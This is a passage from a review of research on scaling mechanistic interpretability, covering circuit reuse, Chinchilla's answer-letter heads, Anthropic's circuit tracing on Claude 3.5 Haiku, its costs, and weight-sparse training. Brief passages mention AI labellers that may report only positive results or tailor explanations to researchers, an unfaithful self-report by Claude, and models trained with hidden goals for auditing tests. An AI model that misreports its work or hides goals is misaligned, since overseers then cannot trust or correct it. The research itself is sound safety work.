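The evidence from language models is weaker than the evidence from artificial tasks. For some tokens, the loss drops sharply at one model size, but for most it falls at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret this as several quanta contributing to one prediction, but acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also grouped 10,000 of the smallest Pythia model's predictions by the similarity of their gradients, hoping that each group would correspond to a quantum. Many groups were coherent, such as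 one for continuing a numerical sequence. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, and the difference from the predicted −1.08 is within the method's large uncertainty.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls as parameters increase, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. Michaud and colleagues treated quanta as independent, but suggest that a hierarchy, in which some skills depend on others, may be more realistic.

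### Combinations of skills

If skills can combine, the number of things a model can do grows much faster than the number of skills. A thousand skills taken four at a time give about 4 × 10¹⁰ combinations. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) proposes an explanation for how models become competent at such combinations without seeing them all in training.

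They imagine a diagram that links each short piece of text to every skill needed to understand it. In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", for example, a reader must work out who "they" refers to, which takes grammar and some knowledge of the world. They define a model's competence at a skill as its success rate on multiple-choice questions about texts that need that skill, and its competence at a combination of skills as its success rate on questions about texts that need all of them.

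Arora and Goyal start from measured scaling laws and don't try to explain how training works. Under these laws, ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data roughly halve the avoidable loss. They assume that this loss closely tracks mistakes on the questions, then prove that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

A small improvement in each skill can produce a larger improvement on texts that need several skills. If errors are independent and the error rate per skill halves from 10% to 5%, success on texts that need four skills rises from 66% to 81%. Success on texts that need eight rises from 43% to 66%, so the model now handles eight skills about as well as it used to handle four.

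There can easily be more combinations of skills than pieces of text in the training data. A model that is competent at even 10% of these combinations must then be competent at some that weren't in its training data. This suggests that the model has some general way of combining skills, but the theory doesn't include circuits, so it doesn't describe that mechanism.

### How much models reuse

A model can't have a separate circuit for every combination, so the combinations must share parts. If Chinchilla had one circuit for each of those 40 billion combinations, its 70 billion parameters would allow fewer than two per circuit. With perfect reuse, a researcher would have to explain a thousand sub-circuits and how the model selects and connects them, instead of 40 billion circuits.

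Measurements so far show that models partly reuse circuits, mostly between closely related tasks. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, split addition in Gemma-2-2B into 64 versions, one for each combination of lengths for two numbers of one to eight digits. For each version, Sun scored the model's roughly 79,000 edges by the effect of ablating each one, then compared the rankings across versions.

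When Sun grouped versions whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6, they formed about five families. One family, for example, contained sums of two equally long numbers, and another contained sums whose first number was longer. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 versions joined a single group. Sun interprets this as a sign that some components matter for arithmetic in general. Within a family, circuits made from the 200 highest-scoring components had many components in common, and some circuits contained others. Merullo and colleagues had earlier found components reused in other tasks.

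Gemma reused circuits less than it could have. Adding an eight-digit number and a two-digit number should be the same problem in either order, but Gemma used noticeably different circuits for the two orders, and its accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points between them. A researcher who had explained one family would still have work to do on the others.

The two CodeLlama-13B circuits for logical expressions share edges that make up 63% of the smaller circuit and 45% of the larger one. Both circuits perform the same task on different types of prompt, so overlap between unrelated tasks could be much lower. Even similar overlap would leave much to explain in each circuit. If each new circuit had 100 components and 60 of them were already explained from earlier circuits, researchers would have to explain 40 instead of 100, but the total work would still grow in proportion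 to the number of circuits. It would level off only if the share of new components kept falling as researchers explained more of the model.

A reused component may also need more than one explanation, as induction heads do in copying and in IOI. A researcher who recognises such a head in a new circuit has a useful starting point, but still has to check what its output does there.

### Which of these abilities have circuits

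Researchers have made the most progress on arithmetic. GPT-3 needed 13 billion parameters to begin adding three-digit numbers, but Sun could study addition in a model with about 2 billion. In Llama-3.1 8B, Mueller and colleagues used an automated search to find almost perfectly faithful circuits for two-digit arithmetic. These results locate the important edges, but don't explain step by step how either model adds numbers of any length.

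Researchers have traced part of how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla chooses its answers to multiple-choice questions. Wei and colleagues reported this ability as emergent in Chinchilla, among other models, so the circuit comes from a model of the size they studied. But a circuit for choosing an option may not explain the knowledge behind the choice, because experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that a jump in MMLU scores can come from learning the answer format.

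Multi-step reasoning is less well understood. Researchers have found circuits for logical expressions in CodeLlama-13B but don't know what those circuits compute, and step-by-step reasoning in Llama-2 7B runs through several parallel pathways rather than one circuit. Barez and colleagues warn that, as models grow, reasoning emerges "that we cannot yet trace". Reasoning is hard to trace partly because of its length. A circuit like the one for IOI explains the choice of a single token, while a worked solution to a maths problem may contain hundreds of tokens, each depending on the ones before it.

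## What has been explained in large models, at what cost, and how much is enough

Most known circuits were found in models with at most a few billion parameters. Teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each had partial success explaining particular behaviours in much more capable models.

### How Chinchilla picks a letter

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The prompt lists four answers labelled A to D and ends just before the letter the model has to supply. The researchers scored three Chinchilla models on the letter they chose and, separately, on the text of the answer, with guessing expected to score 25% in both cases.

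| Parameters | Right letter | Right text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model seems to have some of the knowledge without being able to choose the letter of the right answer. Lieberum and colleagues confirmed this with questions that need no knowledge, such as which option matches a given word, on which only the largest model beat chance. They suspect that this ability appears only at large scale because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, since the task isn't especially hard. They studied how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to its letter, but not how it knows the answer.

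The methods that worked on small models needed little change. Every component adds to the residual stream, so the researchers could measure each one's direct contribution to each letter's logit from a single run. Of Chinchilla's 5,200 heads and MLP blocks, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks accounted for 80% of the direct contributions in favour of the right letter. When the researchers ran Chinchilla on one question but replaced these 45 components' outputs with those from a second question, the model usually gave the second question's letter.

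The most informative heads were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and raise that letter's logit. Earlier heads carry information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, where the correct letter heads use it in their queries. Some of the other 32 heads always attend to the same letter, whichever answer is right.

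Lieberum and colleagues then examined what the correct letter heads match. A query or key in Chinchilla is a list of 128 numbers, but on questions with answers labelled A to D, they could compress it to three with no loss of performance. In one head, the keys for the four letters formed clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query pointed towards the correct letter's corner. Four points all the same distance apart need three dimensions, just as the three arrows on the clock face needed two.

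This suggested that the heads identify "the Nth item in the list", whatever its label. Lieberum and colleagues tested this by changing the prompts. Removing the introductory sentence or changing the punctuation between answers made little difference. But when they replaced the labels A to D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the compressed queries and keys recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, these heads seemed to contribute nothing, though Chinchilla did badly on those prompts. The heads therefore rely partly on position in the list and partly on something specific to the letters A to D.

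The study shows that a small, identifiable group of components can carry out one narrow step in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The group covers only the end of the circuit, and the researchers tested it on six topics that Chinchilla was good at. Their measurements also conflicted for the two components with the largest direct contributions, which had much smaller effects when patched. The researchers couldn't explain why. They described the work as very labour-intensive and called for more automation.

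### How circuit tracing works

Lieberum and colleagues treated each MLP block as a single component, so they couldn't see what happened inside it. Anthropic's circuit tracing breaks the MLP blocks' work into features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which has six steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP block, but each feature of a CLT reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to imitate the MLP blocks at that layer and every later one.
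2. Put the CLT in place of the MLP blocks. This gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads.
3. Choose a prompt and correct the replacement model for it. At each layer and token, an error node supplies whatever the CLT got wrong. The researchers also fix the attention patterns at the original model's values. On this prompt, the corrected version gives exactly the original output.
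4. Draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the likely next tokens. The weight of an edge from a feature is the feature's activation times the strength of its connection to the target.
5. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
6. Work out what the remaining features respond to, group similar ones by hand, and test the resulting account by suppressing or boosting those groups in the original model.

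Because the attention patterns are fixed, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 1.0 from features for Texas, 0.7 from features for capitals and 0.3 from an error node. Its total input is 2.0, and 15% of that is unexplained. That share can't be traced further back, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

Letting features write to several layers shortens the paths through the graph. Models often strengthen the same concept layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) merged them into features at layer 1, and the average path from prompt to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is less accurate if the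 original model goes through the steps that were merged.

### How closely the replacement matches the model

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest CLT | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |
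| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Haiku's CLT has three times as many features as the other CLT but nearly twice the error. This fits the earlier evidence that more capable models need larger dictionaries, although the two CLTs also differed in their training data and sparsity penalties. Anthropic hasn't published either model's parameter count, so the comparison doesn't give a scaling exponent.

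Without error nodes, the 18-layer replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These excluded easy cases, where the original model was more than 80% confident.

With error nodes, the two models' outputs match by construction, so this is no evidence that their mechanisms are the same. A better test is to make the same change to both models and compare the effects. One layer after the change, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences grew over further layers, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse.

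Pruning the graph loses more of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that asks for an acronym, using a measure called completeness. It is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from nodes still in the graph, excluding error nodes.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The default setting keeps 55 nodes. Raising completeness from 0.70 to 0.87 would more than quadruple the number of nodes a person has to read.

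### What the graphs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The clearest successes are explanations of short chains of reasoning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento". The trace also showed direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

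In rhyming couplets, Haiku sometimes chose the last word of a line before starting the line. When the first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made Haiku write a different line ending in "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the sum at around 92. Another works like a lookup table for last digits, in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together they produce 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91, so the account isn't exact.

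One result, from a comparison of only two models, suggests that greater size can make interpretation easier. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. When Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, the same core features are active, so researchers can explain much of the task once instead of three times.

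Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even in those they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They most consistently found "massive complexity", even on simple prompts.

### What the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. Their circuit-tracing graph traced the answer "B" to features that respond just after "(B)" on the correct option, but didn't show how Haiku determined that 1945 was correct. That step depends on which tokens the attention heads attend to, and circuit tracing takes the attention patterns as given. Lieberum and colleagues, by contrast, could explain part of what Chinchilla's heads attend to, but not what its MLP blocks compute.

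Error nodes can also hide the mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku, in scrambled spelling and capitals, to write malware, it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive feature can be the reason for an answer. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer. They are on by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that these features are off, among tens of millions of others that are also off. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person.

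Larger dictionaries can make features too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. The features became less general as the CLT grew. A larger dictionary captures more of the model, but the researcher has to group more features by hand to describe the same step.

### What happened when others tried it

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing these graphs for open models. Later that year, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind compared their experiences in a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. By then, the software supported models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and users had made more than 7,000 graphs on a public website.

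According to the joint report, the graphs were generally sensible and reproduced many of the original findings, but some parts were uninterpretable and others were missing. In many cases, the graphs had too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. The behaviours were also less interesting than Haiku's because the models were smaller.

The joint report also questions the explanation of addition. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry. Transcoders are trained to preserve information but not this geometry, so they may split a smooth structure into many separate features that look like entries in a lookup table. The lookup features in Haiku might therefore be partly an artifact of the transcoder. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds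 numbers in general.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a mechanism that researchers had already studied by hand. The CLT for GPT-2 small had 589,824 features, and its replacement model chose the right token 59% of the time. The team traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which has to be completed with a later year.

The CLT found relevant features without the careful experiments the earlier researchers had needed, but the result was messier. One feature contributed only when the starting year was 11. Another promoted small numbers, which works against the task. This may be partly because Goodfire selected its features from one prompt, whereas the earlier study had combined many. But size alone can't explain the messier result, because this model has only 124 million parameters.

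### The cost of larger models and longer prompts

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on an H100 chip, while training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. The larger model has 4.5 times as many parameters but needs 18 times as much compute, so compute grows roughly as model size to the power of 1.9. This exponent depends partly on their assumption that the larger model would need 2.5 times as many features and three times as much training data. The rest of the increase comes from the model's greater width and depth.

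Storage can be a problem even for small models. According to the joint report, saving the activations from every layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes. Most researchers keep only a small stock of activations and refill it during training.

Once the CLT is trained, the computation needed to trace a prompt depends more on the prompt's length than on the dictionary's size. With 235 active features per token, a 50-token prompt in Haiku has about 12,000 active features, and a 5,000-token prompt has about 1.2 million. The number of possible edges grows with the square of the prompt's length, so the longer prompt would have about 10,000 times as many. Tracing each feature takes a backward pass, so researchers can save time by starting at the output and following only the most influential features.

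The human work is harder to speed up. In March 2025, Anthropic wrote that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. At three hours per graph and one graph per token, tracing a 500-token solution to a maths problem would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. Researchers could skip many predictable tokens, but they would have to identify them first.

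The joint report lists long prompts as an unsolved problem and leaves open whether graphs for thousands of tokens would depend on a few important positions or spread across the whole text. Google DeepMind and Goodfire have since built dictionaries for much larger models, but researchers still have to work out how the features interact over a long chain of reasoning.

### Letting AI do the reading

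AI models already write most feature labels, usually with the explain-and-predict method that Bills and colleagues used for neurons. If the predictions are poor, the feature is labeled again. Barez and colleagues report that newer systems also explain what whole circuits do.

Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They also tried to group features automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. The joint report leaves open how well AI agents could read an attribution graph or carry out the whole cycle of proposing and testing an explanation.

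Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found mistakes they had made when labelling from text examples. For instance, they had labelled a "6 plus 9" feature as one for any sum ending in 5. Most features have no such complete test, so an AI labeller that agrees with people may be repeating their mistakes.

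Barez and colleagues warn that a single AI system can repeat the same error across every feature it labels. It may also report only positive results, or adjust its explanations to suit the researcher. They suggest that experts check a random sample of the labels, such as 5%, and that researchers test each system on mechanisms they already understand.

Even a 5% sample of the labels for Haiku's 30 million features would take one person about 12 years to check, at a minute per label. Estimating the overall error rate takes much less work, because a random sample of 400 labels is enough to get within about five percentage points, whether the dictionary has a million entries or a billion. But such a small sample would almost certainly miss a single mislabelled feature that mattered for safety.

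Researchers can also ask the model to explain itself, which takes almost no effort. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which doesn't match the parallel paths in the graph. Barez and colleagues recommend using such self-reports only as hypotheses to test by other methods.

### Can anyone grasp a complete explanation?

Some researchers think the goal itself is wrong. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue from the size of the explanation:

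1. An advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, but a person can work with only about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
2. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that did the same things.
3. A short explanation must therefore leave a lot out. What it leaves out is mostly unusual cases, which is where failures and risks often arise.

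We can estimate roughly how long a complete account of a model might be from how much information its parameters hold. File size overstates this, because a model typically uses 16 bits to store each parameter but may not need that much precision. If each parameter holds 3.6 bits of useful information, a model with one billion parameters holds about 450 megabytes. A long novel is about a megabyte of text, so that is equivalent to about 450 long novels.

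| Model | Parameters | Information | Equivalent in long novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 56 megabytes | 56 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8 billion | 3.6 gigabytes | 3,600 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 31.5 gigabytes | 31,500 |

These figures assume that each model is filled to capacity. A different number of bits per parameter would change every row by the same factor. As long as that number doesn't depend on size, the length of a complete account grows in proportion to the model. This is much slower than the exponential growth in possible circuits, but the account still becomes far too long for anyone to read.

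The same arithmetic weakens the claim that large models are a special case. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a kilobyte covers only about 2,200 parameters, so GPT-2 small doesn't fit into a paragraph either. Researchers were still able to describe how it performs IOI in four steps, because an explanation of one behaviour doesn't have to include everything else the model has stored.

A complete account of a model also doesn't have to be short enough for one person to remember, because people could look things up in it as they do in an encyclopaedia. If much of a model's information consists of separate facts, researchers could explain once how the model retrieves a fact and then list the facts. Nobody has measured how much of a large model could be described this way.

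Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases is harder to answer. The 26-head IOI circuit does not account for most of GPT-2 small's mistakes, and the "Nth item" explanation only partly accounts for Chinchilla's behaviour with random letters. Researchers can explain some exceptions by making the explanation longer, as Zhang and colleagues did for the IOI circuit, but they have to know which exceptions to look for.

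Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record, describing its returns as "roughly nonexistent". They point out that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests in Google DeepMind's tests, and write that Chinchilla's components performed worse after a slight change in the task's format. The Chinchilla claim is only partly right, since changes to the punctuation and introduction had little effect and the drop came from changing the labels. They also don't discuss the Haiku results, which Anthropic had published seven weeks earlier.

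They would rather start from high-level properties, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. In representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop, researchers look for a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. This doesn't require a list of circuits, so the work needn't grow with their number, but it also doesn't explain how the model produces the pattern.

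### Partial answers or a complete account

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much they need to explain. Barez and colleagues describe an ambitious programme, which aims for complete causal understanding regardless of the resources required, and a pragmatic one, which aims for immediate improvements in safety without complete understanding. Researchers in the ambitious programme judge an explanation by its faithfulness and by whether someone could use it to simulate the model. Those in the pragmatic programme judge a method by its performance on a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem.

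The joint report is largely pragmatic. In their introduction, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the field to biology, which uses different models for molecules, organisms and ecosystems. They note that researchers discovered many important facts about language models just by observing behaviour, and recommend looking inside a model when its behaviour leaves a question open. They think existing tools can already answer many important questions and want researchers to spend more time using them.

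Nanda and Lindsey suggest checking answers with more tests in which the truth is already known. In these tests, one team trains a model to have a secret, such as a hidden goal, and another team tries to discover it. Researchers could also measure how long it takes to get from a strange behaviour to a correct explanation. By these standards, a method can succeed on a large model even if nearly all of the model remains unexplained.

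Ameisen and colleagues have a more ambitious long-term aim of describing a model in understandable units whose connections hold for every input. They acknowledge that graphs for single prompts fall short. When they looked for connections that hold across all prompts, they ran into interference. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still appear strongly connected. Most connections among features used for addition made sense, but elsewhere they were usually hard to interpret.

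One reason to want fuller coverage, according to Lindsey and colleagues, is that their method can catch a problem if the researchers are lucky but could easily miss one. Finding nothing would therefore be only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and an inspection would detect it 25% of the time. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7%. With a 99% detection rate, the same result would lower it to about 0.1%.

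How much of a model researchers need to explain depends on what they want to show. They can show that a model plans a rhyme or has a hidden goal with one well-tested circuit. But to show that it has no hidden goal, they would have to account for nearly everything in it that could produce one, and there is more to check in a larger model.

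## Training models so that their circuits stay small

Researchers usually look for circuits in already trained models. Ordinary training rewards only accurate prediction, so it gives no direct incentive for small circuits. Some researchers have tried to change this, either by limiting how a model's parts can connect during training or by retraining an existing model to use fewer connections. If these methods work, the difficulty of interpreting a model depends on its training as well as its size.

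### Holding most weights at zero

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly all the parameters (weights) are nonzero, so each neuron has thousands of connections, and even a circuit with few neurons can have many edges.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models in which as few as 1 in 1,000 weights are nonzero. Leo Gao had earlier led OpenAI's work on dictionaries for GPT-4. The new models are much smaller, with a design like GPT-2's, and learned only from Python code. Training worked as follows:

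1. The model starts dense. After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix, whether positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero.
2. The share of weights it keeps falls steadily over the first half of training, then stays fixed.
3. A weight at zero still receives updates. It returns if an update makes it large enough to be among those the program keeps.

A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread one concept across many parts of the residual stream, so this training discourages superposition. The researchers also allowed only one in four values to be nonzero in most activations. They gave the model a separate dense table of which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights didn't have to store that information.

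### Sixteen times fewer edges

To measure the circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. Their circuits are made of very small components, such as single neurons and single numbers within a query, key or value. Each edge is one nonzero weight, so their edge counts can't be compared with counts of edges between heads.

For each task, they trained a mask over the components, much as Edge Pruning does over edges. The mask removed a component by fixing it at its average value over the training text. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

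The sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Equal loss matters here, since a weak model might have small circuits only because it does less. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the rest of the model couldn't easily replace it.

### One circuit from input to output

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same is true of single marks. One sparse model does this with 12 components and 9 edges:

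1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP block help to write two numbers into the residual stream. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, a later attention head uses a query that is always about the same. Its keys come from the first number, so it attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
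3. The head copies the second number to the current position.
4. If that number is positive, it raises the logit of the double mark. If it is negative, it raises the logit of the single mark.

The two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think researchers could have understood a circuit this isolated without choosing a task first. Each circuit the team interpreted by hand took one researcher about a day.

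A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and another checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so a long nested list can produce the same signal as a short flat one.

Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and that extra open brackets in an earlier comment would make it close a flat list twice. Both predictions were right for the full model, and dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Correctly predicting mistakes on new prompts is stronger evidence for the explanation than a faithfulness score on the original prompts. But this simple explanation leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections.

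### What happens when sparse models grow

For a model of a given size, there is a trade-off between predicting well and having small circuits. Gao and colleagues measured this trade-off in models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights and about 10 million to 1 billion total parameters.

| Change | Held fixed | Prediction | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| More parameters in total | Number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
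| Fewer nonzero weights | Total parameters | Worse | Smaller |
| More training text | Model design | Better | Usually larger |

Larger models did better on both measures because they had more places to put the same number of nonzero weights. The positions of a million nonzero weights can hold about 4.7 million bits if there are 10 million possible places, and 11.4 million bits if there are a billion. Spreading the same number of weights over more neurons also gives each neuron fewer connections.

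The first row shows that a wider model can predict better with smaller circuits, but all the added parameters are offset by zeros. If size means the number of nonzero weights, the second row gives the more familiar result that a larger model predicts better and has larger circuits. The experiment therefore shows that capability alone doesn't determine circuit size, but it doesn't show that dense models get easier to interpret as they grow.

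Gao and colleagues write that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. Even GPT-2 small has more nonzero weights than that.

### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that AI chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on its specialised matrix units and only about 60 trillion on its other units. Scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks, so the chip must either waste work on zeros or use the slower units. Training also calculates updates for every weight, including those that are zero.

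Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap but not close it, because even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place. They would like to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, whose training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. If such a model still needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute at that size, training it would take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A training run of that size is possible, but it would be very expensive for a model only as capable as one from 2020.

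### Bridges to a dense model

A sparse model would be more useful if its circuits also explained a dense model that people already use. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a "bridge" before each attention layer and MLP block to translate activations between the two models in either direction. Training rewarded accurate translation. It also rewarded matching the dense model's predictions when a computation started in one model and finished in the other.

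The researchers tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. They gave it a string that opened with a double quotation mark, found the number in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, and changed it to the value for a single one. When they translated this change into the dense model, its probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit to a number that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

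The edits show that the two models' representations partly correspond, but not that the dense model computes the answer with the same circuit. Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

### Small circuits that mislead

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, though the advantage was less consistent on one of the three tasks. Drori then tested whether the circuits matched what the full models did.

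One test used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could find the answer from the first name or take a shortcut and pick the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the shortcut. Drori repeated the pruning with 100 different random seeds, and 77 runs produced circuits that did well on the original prompts. Many of those 77 circuits used the shortcut and were almost always wrong when the genders matched.

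Drori also pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which "is" had to follow a male name and "when" a female name. A circuit of about 30 components did this with over 95% accuracy, while choosing "he" or "she" correctly took about 10. Pruning had assembled a behaviour that the full model had no reason to have. In other circuits, pruning changed what some components represented.

Drori points out that these failures concern the pruning method and don't show that sparse training is a mistake. Drori also removed components by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had replaced them with averages. Setting them to zero gave smaller circuits. Averages might have been more faithful, but circuits for "he" or "she" would then have needed about 100 components. Nobody yet knows whether the 16-fold advantage would remain under a pruning method that reliably rejects unfaithful circuits.

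In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero instead of pruning the model, and recorded where its predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a quotation mark". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a rule that reliably passed on new text.

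| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights easier to describe, even if the pruned circuits have faults. But most nonzero weights still have no reliable rule for when they matter, and such a rule doesn't describe what a weight contributes.

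### Making attention sparse in an existing model

Researchers have tested sparse attention on much larger models, partly because they can add it after ordinary training. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrained GPT-2 small and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They define an attention edge as one head's connection from one token to another. Ordinary attention gives every earlier token some weight, so all these edges are active.

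A gate added to each edge opens or closes at random, with a probability that depends on how well the query matches the key. Retraining reduces the expected number of open gates as long as the model's loss stays below a target. If the loss rises above the target, retraining automatically puts more weight on prediction and less on closing gates.

| | GPT-2 small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
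| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss after retraining | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention edges still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of the target. In a 64-token text, each head has 2,080 possible edges, so 0.22% is about five edges. The increase in OLMo's loss means that it gives the right token about 4% less probability on average, which is a small decrease given that more than 99% of the gates are closed.

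The circuits also got smaller. Draye and colleagues needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads, depending on the task and model, and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges to explain 90% of the original preference for the right answer. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the number of heads fell from 61 to 9, and the remaining heads had cleaner induction patterns. Fewer edges don't always mean a much simpler explanation, though, because the number of heads fell much less.

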